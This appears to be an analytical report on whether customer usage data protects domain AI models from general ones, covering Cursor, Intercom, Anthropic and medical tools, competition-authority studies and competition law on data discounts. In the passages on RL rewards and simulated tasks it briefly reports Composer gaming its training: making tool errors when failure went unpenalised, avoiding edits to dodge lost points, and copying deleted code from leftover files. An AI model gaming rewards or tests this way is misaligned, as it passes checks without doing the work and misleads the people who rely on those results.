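The five drug companies that improved OpenFold3 keep their lead only while nobody else can build an equally good model without their data. In most fields, the rival model is most likely to be a general one, trained on enormous amounts of text and sold for every kind of work. If general models soon catch up with domain models, customer data will do little to protect its holders' lead.

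General models caught up quickly in finance. In 2023 Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT from scratch on roughly equal amounts of general text and financial documents from its own archive. The model beat others of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, Li and co-authors gave general models some of the same public tests, and OpenAI's GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on most of them. On questions about companies' financial reports, GPT-4 got 76% right, against 43% for BloombergGPT. A stronger general model had made up for the missing archive, at least on public tests, but outsiders could not run Bloomberg's internal tests, where the archive might have mattered more.

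### Coding models that learn from their users

Most companies that train domain models start from an existing model and train it on records of people at work as well as documents. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept and reject.

Cursor now does something similar with Composer, its model for longer jobs. It uses reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that earn a high reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor gives users a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens from their interactions and converts their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model, checks that it hasn't become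 worse on a set of tests, and releases it.

Cursor used A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, to measure the effect of training Composer 1.5 on usage data. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, though Cursor can repeat the training several times a day. The tests are the closest thing to a direct measurement of what usage data adds to a coding model, but Cursor ran them itself.

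Artificial Analysis, an outside company that compares AI models, tested a later version, Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it ranked third on the company's index of coding agents, first on a set of hard programming tasks, and second on both time and cost per task. These results are better evidence of quality than Cursor Bench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' requests. But they provide little evidence about the effect of customer data in particular, because Cursor started from the open weights of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, then trained it on a large collection of code and on simulated programming jobs.

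Cursor's training method favours vendors with many users. Jackson and colleagues want nearly all the data to come from the model version they are training, because learning from another version's behaviour is harder and more likely to go wrong. The signal is also noisy, so each update needs a lot of data. If an update takes 2 billion tokens and each user generates a million a day, a vendor with 9,600 users can update its model every five hours, while one with 400 users can do so every five days. Buying a competitor's old logs would help the smaller vendor less than attracting more users of its own.

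### Claude Code and the gains of 2025

Mario Zechner, who develops the open-source coding tool Pi, credits usage data with a much larger effect. InternetUA's *Дані користувачів замість повної оплати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes his explanation for the jump in coding agents' abilities between April and October 2025. He says Claude Code kept all its sessions by default and Anthropic used them for reinforcement learning.

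Anthropic's published policies contradict most of this. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (28 August 2025) introduced the setting that lets the company train on consumers' chats and coding sessions, but only new or resumed ones. Until then, Anthropic had used such data only if users explicitly switched training on, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), a note for a project that tracks changes in companies' terms.

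The new data is unlikely to have had much effect, given the release dates. Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025, before the change, so sessions from the new setting can't have contributed to them. It released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, a month after the change, and would have had only a few weeks to use those sessions.

Zechner could still be right that records of coding work mattered. Some users had opted in earlier, and anyone who reported a bug from inside Claude Code sent Anthropic the full conversation, including code. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists coding sessions that users chose to share and says the company may also use data from employees' work with unreleased models. Programmers at an AI company can produce many useful sessions without any customer's permission.

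Anthropic hasn't published how much any of this improved its models. AIAL, a Dublin research group that reviews such summaries, complains in its review, *Claude Opus 5*, that Anthropic describes its training data only at a high level and doesn't list the services that supplied user data. To settle Zechner's claim, Anthropic would have to train the same model with and without the sessions and report the difference.

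### Intercom's customer support models

Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions for other businesses. Fin's main answering model used to come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Intercom said in *Announcing Fin Apex* that it had moved almost all English-language chats and emails to its own model, Apex 1.0. At one large gaming company, the share of issues that Fin resolved rose overnight from 68% to 75%.

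That jump probably overstates what Intercom's data was worth, because Apex replaced Claude Sonnet 4.0, which was no longer Anthropic's best model. Intercom gave VentureBeat a comparison with newer ones:

| Model | Issues resolved without a human |
|---|---|
| Apex 1.0 | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.6% |

Apex leads the best general models by two percentage points, so a business with 100,000 issues a month would pass 26,900 to its staff instead of 28,900. If each issue costs $5 to handle, the business would save $10,000 a month. Intercom also describes Apex as faster and far cheaper than the general models, which may matter as much to a business that handles millions of conversations.

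Intercom has kept improving its models since then. According to Fin's product page, Apex 2.0 has 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than the first version. Another model, for requests that take several steps, has 15% more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5 and makes 37% fewer false statements. If Sonnet 5 resolved 50 of 100 requests, that model would resolve 57 or 58. Fin calls Sonnet 5 the best general model it tested for this work, but Anthropic has released stronger ones.

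All these figures come from Intercom, which sells the product, and they don't separate the possible causes of Apex's performance. Apex may do better because Intercom trained it on customers' conversations, or because Intercom fitted it closely to Fin's instructions and search tools. Intercom could have done part of that fitting with invented conversations.

Intercom trains on conversations after removing details that identify people. It excludes some customers, including those with workspaces in Europe or Australia and those with a business associate agreement, a contract that American law requires when a supplier handles patients' data. A model trained this way therefore learns much more about subjects such as refunds than about hospitals.

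### Medical tools against general models

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2025) independently compared two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 1,000 test items came from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and HealthBench, which scores answers to realistic health questions against criteria that doctors wrote. The general models consistently did better, and GPT-5 did best. The medical products did worse on measures including completeness and awareness of context.

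As with BloombergGPT, the specialised products' main advantage was a collection of trusted documents. The test may favour general models, because their developers could have accidentally trained on the exam questions and because HealthBench comes from OpenAI, which also makes GPT-5. The test also required no patient records. Epic's private database would be much harder to replace for a hospital that wants to predict which of its patients will return within a month.

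### Documents, corrections and records of work

The domain models that look best in these comparisons learned from attempts at a task and their results, while those that relied mainly on documents did worse. The evidence is only suggestive, because the companies differ in many other ways, but there are good reasons to expect this pattern.

A model picks up facts and vocabulary by training on documents, but it can often get the same facts by searching those documents when it answers a question. Apex itself works from each business's help articles rather than from what it learned in training. A company can therefore let any vendor's model search its manuals without letting the vendor train on them, which removes most of the value of training on them. Training remains useful for knowledge that no single page contains, such as a pattern across ten years of claims.

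Expert corrections are more useful per word. When a lawyer rewrites a bad clause the model drafted, training on both versions can make the better one more likely. But each correction takes a professional's time. It also shows only what the expert would do, so a model that copies corrections perfectly ends up about as good as the experts who wrote them.

A record of an agent's steps avoids that limit if the outcome can be checked. Suppose a programmer asked an agent to fix a bug, and a test shows whether the fix works. A developer can save the original code, the request and the test, then have a newer model attempt the job eight times. If two attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. A common training method subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, so the two that passed get +0.75 and the six that failed get −0.25. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely,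 even if no human would have thought of them.

If all eight attempts pass, or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This happens often when a task is easy:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Tasks with no training value |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

Developers need a steady supply of tasks that their current model sometimes fails, and customers who push an agent to its limits provide them. In *Hard-Won Lessons from Building Effective AI Coding Agents* (2025), Nik Pash of Cline, which makes a coding agent, describes how to turn real failures into tasks that a developer can run again and check. Such a task can be useful for years, until models solve it every time, whereas the original transcript shows only what an older model did.

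Not every log can become such a task. Meta's contributors send it prompts and answers, and an agent's later prompts often include test results, so Meta may learn the same day whether a fix worked. But it doesn't get a working copy of the whole codebase, and it can't easily tell whether the programmer discarded the fix a week later. An editor like Cursor can more easily record that.

User reactions are also less reliable than tests. At one point Cursor discarded any example in which Composer tried to use a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make such errors when it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty for them. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor found both problems and changed its rewards. A company that bought the same logs without running the product would have had more trouble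 noticing them.

### What can replace customer data

A developer without customers can hire experts to write tasks and checks for the answers. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 reports that the company obtains private datasets from third parties in many fields. If an expert charges $100 an hour and finishes two tasks an hour, 10,000 tasks would cost $500,000, a minor expense for a leading lab but a significant one for a start-up. Experts can supply what a profession knows, such as how to read a balance sheet, but not what only one company knows, such as a freight insurer's private method for spotting inflated claims.

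Simulated tasks are cheaper still. According to a DEV Community article, Cursor made some of the tasks for Composer 2.5 by deleting a feature from a real codebase with good tests and asking the model to rebuild it, using the tests to check the result. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for this version as for the previous one, even though it had an unusually rich supply of user data. This suggests that synthetic and user data are at least partial substitutes in coding.

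Simulations have their own problems. The model sometimes recovered the deleted code from leftover files instead of rewriting it. Federico Cassano, who works on Composer, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake. Jackson and colleagues say the user is the hardest part to simulate, and they turned to live data for this reason. Real customers should therefore matter most in work where success depends on a person's reaction, such as customer support, and much less in coding tasks with a good test.

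A developer can also train on a stronger model's outputs. This transfers the stronger model's skills, often at low cost, but not private facts that the model never learned. Anthropic and Meta also contractually forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models. A frontier lab faces no such restriction on its own models. Anthropic generated some of Opus 5's synthetic data with models that it doesn't sell, so outsiders could not have made the same data even by violating those terms.

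Some programmers want to create a public substitute. In March 2026 Zechner called for a free repository of real coding sessions, in a post copied in Traces' *Confirming Project Matches Tweet Request*, so that small labs and hobbyists could have the data that large companies collect. Trace Commons' *An open commons for code agent traces* invites people to donate sessions, which the project's software anonymizes on the donor's computer. Because the project accepts only work on public, openly licensed code, it could help a newcomer with ordinary programming but not with a bank's thirty-year-old payment system.

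### Companies that keep their data to themselves

Businesses have become more careful about what they send to the leading labs. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all chats with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days. Many companies objected strongly, according to Forlini's *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (2026). By September, some were limiting which models their staff could use and for what, according to a report by The Information cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*.

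These limits probably reduce the labs' revenue more than their supply of training data, since OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business customers' content by default. Both companies collect metadata about how customers use their products. Anthropic says it combines and anonymises this metadata and doesn't train on it. A lab could still use such metadata to see which kinds of work are growing, and so which experts to hire.

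Large companies also pay a lot to keep control of their data. According to Drecksler (2026), in *Meta discounts Muse Spark by about 95%*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observes that they stay on enterprise plans even when consumer subscriptions cost one-tenth to one-twentieth as much, mostly because of data retention and internal rules. Meta's contributor discount is about the same size, so it may not tempt them either.

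A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines keeps its data in-house and can train the model on its own records. Amazon Web Services' *Customizing multiturn AI agents with reinforcement learning* reports that reinforcement learning could make agents much better at a specialised job, even with fairly little data. Amazon has an interest in this result because it rents out computers for such training. Forlini adds that open models take more expertise to run and may lag behind the leading labs' products in areas such as coding and financial analysis.

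Whether adapting an open model is worthwhile depends on how far it lags behind the best general model. Suppose the best general model handles 80% of an insurer's claims correctly and the best open one handles 74%. Adapting the open model gives the insurer a more accurate model only if its own data adds more than six points. If the data adds nine, the insurer reaches 83%, but the next general model might reach 86%. The insurer can then train a newer open model on the same claims. Bloomberg had no similarly cheap way to update the model it had trained from scratch.

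### Who can control a domain model

A frontier lab is likely to control the best model when the work relies on general skills and a computer can check the result. Coding is the main example. Anthropic can improve Claude with simulated jobs, its own employees' sessions and data that users choose to share, and a gain in general reasoning helps with every programming language. A customer that withholds its logs therefore barely slows the lab's progress in such a field.

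A software vendor has the advantage when it follows the work through to its outcome, many of its customers do similar work, and their contracts let it train on the results. It also needs a good base model to adapt. Intercom meets these conditions in customer support. Its *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform* announced that it is selling other companies access to its models, so businesses that don't use Fin may come to depend on Intercom too.

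A lab that lacks this kind of data can buy the vendor. In its Apex announcement, Intercom predicted that labs would have to acquire the tests that specialised companies use, or the companies themselves. Cursor developed Composer 2.5 with SpaceXAI, and the two then began training a much larger model from scratch, according to Pulse 2.0's *Cursor*. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, so it now owns both a frontier lab and one of the richest sources of coding data. Neither Cursor's customers nor its earlier model suppliers could prevent this.

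A data owner can keep control of the model if its records are rare, it has enough of them to train on alone, and it can pay people to build and update the model. Eli Lilly, for example, trains its models on data from its own experiments, which no AI vendor sees when selling software, and decides through TuneLab which other companies may use the models. Most hospitals and insurers have rare records but lack the volume and the staff.

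A consortium makes sense when no member has enough data alone and the members are similar enough in size to agree on terms. It keeps control of the model only if its contract prevents the coordinator from reusing it. The five drug companies in the AISB network's first project have such terms, and their protein structures come from experiments that a frontier AI lab can't yet replace with simulation. To match their data, the AI lab would have to buy structures from other drug companies or pay for thousands of experiments.

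## What competition authorities have found about data in AI markets

Most evidence on how customer data affects AI models comes from companies that sell such models. Competition authorities can often get better evidence, because some of them can order companies to hand over contracts and internal documents. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used this power to study partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. Other official work relies on surveys or published research, and many early official statements about data in AI were warnings about the future.

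### Warnings in 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, the FTC told the US Copyright Office that AI might further lock in the dominance of large technology companies, partly because they control large stores of training data. In a January 2024 consultation, the European Commission asked about the role of data in generative AI. In May 2024, Jonathan Kanter, then the Justice Department's top antitrust official, said that feedback effects might let dominant firms control the new markets. A month later, Andreas Mundt, who runs the German competition authority, warned that AI would be a "first-class fire accelerator" for conduct that harms competition.

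Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) collected these statements to dispute them in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, a think tank's submission to the Justice Department. They argued that officials had little evidence that data protects incumbents. One of their examples was the Furman report, a 2019 review for the UK government, which concluded that data might give an incumbent an "unmatchable" advantage. Its section on such advantages cited only two empirical economic studies, which contradicted each other.

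That criticism applies fairly to the statements above, which describe what might happen. They also mostly concern data that large companies had already gathered from other businesses, rather than logs of people using AI.

### What the cloud companies could see

In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to supply documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. The developers had agreed to spend billions on their partners' cloud services. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) sets out what its staff found, with most names blacked out.

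At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. It wrote internally that this could speed up its development and help it understand the value of high-quality training data. Another cloud company wanted direct access to its partner's data. At least one developer also sought, or planned to seek, training data from its cloud partner's products.

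The plan to train on a partner's outputs is striking because Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms forbid customers to train competing models. A large investor can apparently negotiate for a right that isn't sold to customers on standard terms. The documents show only a plan, though, and the FTC's staff did not establish whether the training took place or improved anything.

The partnerships also gave cloud companies information about demand. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly changes in revenue. All three cloud companies also run platforms that sell other developers' models alongside their own. Microsoft's catalogue had nearly 1,700 models in 2024. At least one of the three companies tracked how often customers chose its own models over the others and used the figures in business decisions. A platform's owner can see this for every developer that sells through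 it, including those that aren't its partners.

If a start-up's model for reading invoices suddenly became popular on one of these platforms, the platform's owner would notice within weeks and could start building something similar, while a developer without a platform might hear only rumours. The usage figures would help the owner decide what to build. But they would not include the invoices or customers' corrections, so they would do little to make the owner's model accurate, and model outputs are more useful for that purpose.

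Some partnership terms between AI developers and cloud companies could make it harder for developers to offer discounts to customers who share their data. At least one developer effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as recent as those it sold directly, and one cloud company said it had also sought equal prices. A contract that guarantees equal prices might prevent a developer from offering the discount only to customers who buy from it directly.

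The FTC's staff listed the possible harms as "areas to watch", including the risk that a cloud company might use a partner's information to build competing products. They did not assess the effect on competition, which would have required evidence from other companies in the market.

### A survey of start-ups in India

The Competition Commission of India's *Market study on Artificial Intelligence and Competition*, released in October 2025, relies mainly on interviews, published research and a survey. The Management Development Institute, a business school, did the work. It asked AI start-ups what made it hard to enter the industry, and they could name several obstacles:

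| Barrier to entry | Start-ups that named it |
|---|---|
| Availability of data | 68% |
| Cost of cloud services | 61% |
| Availability of talent | 61% |
| Cost of computing facilities | 59% |
| Access to funding | 56% |
| Cost of data | 39% |
| Vendors' intellectual property rights | 12% |

Data came first, seven percentage points ahead of cloud costs. If a hundred start-ups had answered, a gap that small could easily have been due to chance.

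The answers are more informative about domain models than about general ones, because about two thirds of the start-ups build applications and only 3% work on foundation models, as ProMarket points out. Most of the start-ups (73%) train on open data, and the application developers among them complained that closed data was hard to get. The study's examples of closed data include financial transactions and patients' records. Only 10% of respondents said data was easily available, while 36% said it was not, 31% described access as restricted and 20% said they needed permission.

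This supports the fourth condition for entrenchment, that rivals cannot obtain a substitute, at least as start-ups see it. It is weaker evidence that a lack of data keeps companies out of the market, because everyone who answered had already started a company. The survey left out founders who gave up because they lacked data, so it could understate the problem. It could also overstate the problem, since struggling founders may find it easier to blame scarce data than a poor product. The Commission accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of the figures.

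The institute also surveyed companies that use AI. Of these, 52% thought that large companies with more data had a significant advantage in using it, and another 38% saw some advantage. Most (78%) rely on AI products from outside suppliers. The study treats this as a risk of dependence, but it also means that many companies' records pass through a supplier's software, and the supplier can offer a discount for permission to train on those records.

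The study warns of a data flywheel, in which user data improves AI systems and the better systems attract more users. It cites a 2024 discussion paper from Canada's Competition Bureau for this and offers no Indian measurements of the effect.

The Indian researchers also thought that AI might lower some barriers to entry. In a paper on industries that use AI, the OECD (2025) similarly suggests that AI can replace some labour and reduce the size a firm needs to be efficient, but it lists access to data as a risk. For example, three people with good AI tools might be able to run an insurance brokerage that used to need ten, but they would still need data on past claims to train a model that prices unusual risks.

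### Discounts in the official studies

The FTC's staff looked at discounts on computing that cloud companies gave to AI developers. Some were much larger than certain discounts the companies advertised. For comparison, Google publicly offered about 56% off some AI computing to customers who committed to three years. The developers accepted spending commitments and gave up equity and, in some cases, a share of their revenue.

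The FTC's orders covered the five companies' agreements with one another, so they didn't require information about what AI vendors offer customers in exchange for data. The companies finished supplying information in September 2024, three months before OpenAI began giving free tokens to developers who shared their traffic.

In India, 22% of the start-ups surveyed saw a possibility of predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive out competitors. The concern was that businesses could use AI to find customers who might leave and offer only those customers a very low price, not that AI vendors could sell their own models cheaply.

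Both studies came out before Meta launched its contributor tier in August 2026, so neither evaluates that offer. An authority with the FTC's powers could learn much more than outsiders can, because it could order Meta to produce any internal tests of models trained with and without contributors' logs, and the emails in which managers explained the discount.

### Whether the companies with the most data won

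Manne and colleagues' best evidence against the authorities' warnings is OpenAI's early success. Google had its search logs, and Meta had arguably the world's largest database of actual chats, but OpenAI, a much smaller company, released the first hugely successful chatbot. In April 2023 ChatGPT reportedly had 206.7 million unique visitors, against 19.5 million for Google's Bard. Midjourney, Dall-E and Stable Diffusion also led in image generation, although Google and Meta had enormous collections of pictures.

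Manne and colleagues conclude that engineering mattered more than data, and that having enough data is more important than having the most. They add that an authority that restrained Google and Meta would protect OpenAI from some of its most likely challengers.

These figures describe the first year or so of a new market, and Manne and colleagues acknowledged that the technology was changing quickly. They put ChatGPT's share of visits to online AI tools at about 60%. *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, an article that makes the same argument, describes this as 60% "of the market", but a count of visits excludes spending and most business use.

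A larger problem with using OpenAI's success to judge the data flywheel is that no competitor had a comparable stock of conversations between people and a capable chatbot when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Manne and colleagues themselves argue that the most useful data usually comes from the market a company wants to enter. Someone starting a travel business, they say, would learn more from a travel site's data than from Google's or Facebook's broad profiles of people. By the same reasoning, a new chatbot company should worry less about Google's old searches than about the chats OpenAI has collected since. OpenAI's entry shows that rivals' large stores of loosely related data did not keep it out, but not whether OpenAI's own logs now make entry harder for others.

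OpenAI also had billions of dollars from Microsoft and a supercomputer that Microsoft built for its exclusive use. Its success is therefore better evidence about the value of old data than about a start-up's chances without a rich partner.

Meta's more recent experience in coding partly supports Manne and colleagues. Billions of social media posts did not make Meta an early leader in coding tools. But its contributor discount suggests that it saw some value in coding logs that its other data lacked, though it had other reasons to cut the price.

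Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, argues that incumbents' data is not decisive, because otherwise closed models' lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download, would have widened or at least held steady. On some benchmarks, the best closed model's lead over the best open one fell from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. The cost of running a model about as good as GPT-3.5 also fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

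However, Meta and Google, which have as much user data as almost anyone, both released open models during this period, so the gap between closed and open models is not the same as the gap between companies with a lot of data and companies with little. DeepSeek's R1 supports Abbott's argument better, because the company had no search engine or social network to draw on. The fall in running costs helps businesses that build on an existing model, but it is weak evidence that they can get the data to train a better one. General benchmarks also don't measure the private knowledge that matters in fields such as insurance.

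### Who sets the terms

Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data, Layered Power* that authorities pay too much attention to how much data a company has. Radsch, who directs a journalism centre at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, distinguishes three sources of power: holding a lot of data, deciding who else can use data and on what terms, and collecting new data each time people use the company's products. Each can strengthen the others, and a company can carry the advantage from one market into the next.

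Website owners worry that keeping their pages out of Google's AI features will push those pages down in its search results or remove them entirely. By the end of 2025, more than 60% of Google searches showed an AI-written summary. Few websites can do without visitors from search, so Google can get their content for its AI products without paying them or signing an exclusive contract.

A data licence can be exclusive in one market but not in another. For example, Reddit has licensed its data to both Google and OpenAI, but it also blocked other search engines from indexing its site, so for a time Google was the only search engine with access to it.

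Radsch reviewed public information about deals between data owners and AI developers and found that exclusivity is "extraordinarily rare". Radsch accepts that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive while exclusivity remains rare, but points to other terms that can have a similar effect. For instance, a publisher might receive part of its payment as credits for the developer's AI tools or an affiliated cloud service, and then find it expensive to leave.

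By this standard, a data discount gives the vendor less power than Google has over websites. A programmer who won't share data with Meta can pay the full price or use another vendor, whereas a website that refuses Google may lose most of its readers. A small firm has less choice than that programmer if it can afford an AI tool only at the discounted price. Radsch also notes that companies often make permission to train on users' data a condition of using their free products.

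Abbott and Radsch disagree about synthetic data too. Abbott says newcomers can use it to help make up for missing data. Radsch replies that only a good model can generate good synthetic data, and that developers needed a great deal of real data to build such models. Radsch explicitly exempts synthetic mathematical data and data from simulations with fixed rules. Coding tasks that a computer can check are similar, so Abbott is probably right about coding, while Radsch's objection is stronger in fields such as customer support.

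Radsch's paper is weak because it contains no measurements, not even an estimate of how much YouTube videos or search logs improve Google's models. Google already had all three sources of power in 2023, when its chatbot was far less popular than ChatGPT. AI summaries in search have since given Google a huge audience for its models, but it could have reached that audience through its control of the search page even with ordinary data. To separate the effect of Google's data from the effect of its control of search, one would need to know how good its models would be without the data from its other products.

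The two sides are closer on exclusive contracts. Abbott wants authorities to investigate any that cut rivals off from data they cannot replace, and Radsch would presumably agree. They disagree about non-exclusive control over data, which includes data-for-discount offers like Meta's.

Abbott finds it reassuring that the most useful data for many products belongs to customers. A factory has the readings from its own machines, for example, and a law firm has its own documents. This limits what any vendor can do while the data stays scattered. But if a vendor used a discount to persuade 500 factories to share their maintenance records, it would have a collection that no single factory could match and that a competing vendor might need years to assemble.

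## Competition law on data discounts, data pools and forced sharing

A vendor that offers a discount in exchange for the maintenance records of 500 factories does not break competition law in the United States or the European Union merely by ending up with the best collection. Courts and authorities look at how it got the data and what happened to its rivals. They have decided many cases about low prices, loyalty discounts and exclusive contracts, and a few about shared databases, but these cases are hard to apply to discounts given in exchange for data.

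### The tests for discounts and exclusivity

In the United States, a low price is rarely illegal. Under Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, a plaintiff has to prove that the price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's cost and that the seller was likely to recoup its losses later by charging more than competition would allow. Many courts use average variable cost as the measure. For an AI model, this would include the chips and electricity that each request uses, but probably not the cost of training the model.

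EU law is stricter, but only for dominant firms. Since the AKZO case of 1991, EU courts have presumed that a dominant firm abuses its position if it charges less than its average variable cost. A price above that level but below average total cost is illegal if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor, so a case can depend on evidence of intent, such as managers' emails. The authority doesn't have to prove that the firm could recoup its losses.

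Loyalty discounts can be illegal even when the price covers the seller's costs. Eaton, which dominated the American market for heavy truck transmissions, signed long contracts that gave truck makers rebates if they bought a minimum share of their transmissions from it, ranging from 70% to 97.5%. In 2012 a US appeals court upheld a jury's verdict against Eaton, treating the contracts as partial exclusive dealing. In Europe, Intel gave the computer maker HP rebates if it bought at least 95% of the chips for its business desktops from Intel. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for this and similar conduct in 2009. EU courts later annulled the fine because the Commission had not properly shown that the rebates could exclude an equally efficient rival.

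Exclusive contracts become illegal when they foreclose, or shut rivals out of, a large enough share of the market. US courts usually look for foreclosure of 40% to 50% but accept less when the seller is a monopolist. In its search case against Google, the U.S. Department of Justice argues that 19.4% is enough (*Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States*, 2026).

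The Google case also shows that a contract can be exclusive without banning rivals outright. Google paid $26 billion a year to Apple and others to make it the default search engine on their devices and browsers. These companies could still distribute other search engines in limited ways, but the trial court treated the contracts as exclusive because the remaining routes to users were insignificant.

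### A 92% discount for training rights

A case against Meta's contributor tier would probably fail at the first step, which is proving market power. EU courts presume dominance at about half of a market, and US courts rarely find monopoly power below that. Meta entered the markets for coding tools and model access late, and its strength in social networking wouldn't by itself make it dominant in either. If the leading coding vendor copied the offer, a court would have to go beyond market power and examine the offer itself.

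The next step is to compare price with cost. On the contributor tier, customers pay about $0.10 for a typical million tokens. If serving them costs the vendor $0.30, the price looks predatory, but the vendor would argue that the data customers provide should count as revenue too. If it would otherwise have spent $0.25 on equally useful training material, its total revenue is effectively $0.35, which covers the cost. If the material was worth only $0.10, the total is $0.20, which is below cost.

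How the court values the data matters a great deal. The logs might be worth $2 per million tokens to a vendor because they would let it drive out its competitors and raise prices. A court that counted the full $2 would be excusing a low price because it was likely to create a monopoly. The cost of equivalent training material is a safer measure, although the rarest data may have no equivalent.

A US court would then ask whether the vendor could recoup its losses. The vendor in this example loses 20 cents per million tokens, not counting the value of the data, so it would later have to earn at least that much above the competitive price on a similar amount of traffic. This is difficult when developers can switch vendors by editing a model's name. A lasting lead in data would make it easier, because customers might pay more for the better model even if they could leave.

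In Hagiu and Wright's model, a newcomer also overtakes an incumbent by taking losses early and making profits later. If courts punished every firm that priced this way, they would protect incumbents from the entrants most likely to displace them. The requirement of market power largely prevents this, because newcomers seldom have it.

Meta's discount doesn't cut off its competitors' supply of data, because contributors can still share their own documents with them. The US Supreme Court considered a related problem in 2007, when a sawmill accused Weyerhaeuser, a much larger competitor, of bidding up the price of timber to deprive it of supplies. The court applied a test similar to the one for predatory pricing, under which the sawmill had to prove that Weyerhaeuser's bidding caused Weyerhaeuser to lose money and that it was likely to recoup those losses. Data is harder to corner than timber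 because several companies can use the same data at once.

The last step is to assess the effect on entry. A court would ask how many useful logs a new vendor could still get, and whether it could manage with synthetic data or records from other sources. The loss of logs counts as foreclosure only if the conduct of the vendor offering the discount, rather than its popularity, put them out of reach. A public discount with no exclusivity would therefore be hard to challenge, even if it gave that vendor a large lead in data.

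Different rules apply to consumers' personal data. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that places special duties on the largest platforms. Facebook and Instagram users had to let Meta combine their personal data for advertising or pay for a subscription. The Commission objected that Meta did not offer an equivalent service that used less of their data. This is the closest decided case to a data discount, but it involved social networks covered by the DMA, not an AI model sold to developers.

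### Discounts for a share of the AI budget

Discounts tied to a customer's overall spending raise more familiar concerns. Some large Anthropic customers get more than 30% off, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Is Offering 30% Discounts to Win Bigger AI Budgets*, a summary of The Information's November 2026 report *Anthropic Is Pushing New Products, and Big Discounts*. To qualify for the steepest discounts, some must supply invoices or other documents proving that a set percentage of their AI budget goes to Anthropic. Faisal adds that OpenAI reportedly uses such clauses too.

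Anthropic's standard volume discount for large customers is about 15%. Suppose a vendor offers 30% off to customers that spend at least 80% of their budget with it, and 15% off to everyone else. A company that needs $10 million of AI services at list prices pays $7 million if it buys everything from this vendor.

The company can move $2 million of this work to a rival and keep the larger discount, so the rival only has to match the 30% discount. But if the company moves $4 million of work, it pays the vendor $5.1 million for the rest. To match the vendor's offer, the rival must then do the $4 million of work for $1.9 million, a discount of more than 52%. If both firms' costs are 55% of list prices, the rival would lose $300,000 by matching the offer, while the vendor makes $1.5 million if it keeps the whole account. A discount that is profitable overall can therefore exclude an equally efficient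 rival from part of a customer's business. Intel's fine was annulled because the Commission had made mistakes in a calculation of this kind.

It is uncertain whether Anthropic has enough market power for this to matter. The Decoder reported that 34.4% of businesses using the payments company Ramp paid Anthropic in April 2026, against 32.3% for OpenAI. These figures count customers, not spending, and a company can pay both. US courts also accept direct evidence of market power, such as a firm's ability to raise prices without worrying about its rivals.

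Customers still seem to have a choice. According to Faisal, OpenAI has offered up to 40% off its coding tool, and companies including FedEx and Shopify are building tools that work with several vendors' models. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reported that Anthropic's strict stance on discounts had given OpenAI an opening to offer more flexible terms.

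EU competition rules generally exempt supply agreements if the buyer and seller each have no more than 30% of their markets. An obligation to buy more than 80% of one's needs from the seller counts as a ban on dealing with competitors, which limits the exemption to five years. A discount for spending a set share of one's budget with the vendor would avoid that limit if the share were 80% or less. A dominant vendor could not rely on the exemption.

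Such a discount also affects who gets training data. Anthropic does not train on business customers' content by default, so it may gain few usable logs from the extra work the discount brings. But a company that must spend 80% of its budget with Anthropic can spend only a fifth with other vendors, including any that would train on its logs. A latecomer offering a discount in exchange for data could therefore lose more logs than Anthropic gains.

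### Two opposite risks in data pools

Firms that pool data can harm competition by learning too much about one another or by keeping others out. Admitting more competitors to the pool reduces the risk of exclusion but can increase the risk that members learn too much about their rivals.

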